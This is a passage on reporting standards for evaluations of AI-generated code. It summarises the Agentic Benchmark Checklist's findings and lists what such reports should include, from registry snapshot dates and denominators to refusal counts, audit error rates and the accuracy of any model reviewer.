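Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers the design of tasks, the grading and the report. When they applied it to ten popular benchmarks, none met every reporting criterion, and eight failed to acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. For generated code, a report should state:

- the dates of the responses and of the registry snapshot or lookups, along with the package versions in the test environment;
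- the unit of counting (package mentions, distinct names, responses or tasks) and the denominator of every rate;
- the number of refusals and responses without usable code for each model, and how the score treats them;
- the number of failed lookups and runs without a verdict, with the range of scores they allow;
- the results for the reference solutions and for an empty answer, both of which the checklist recommends;
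- how the evaluator drew the audit sample, how many passes and failures people reviewed, and the false-alarm and false-pass rates for each model;
- the raw and corrected scores, with intervals that include the uncertainty in those error rates;
- the version and instructions of any model reviewer, with evidence of its accuracy, consistency and agreement with people, as the checklist requires.
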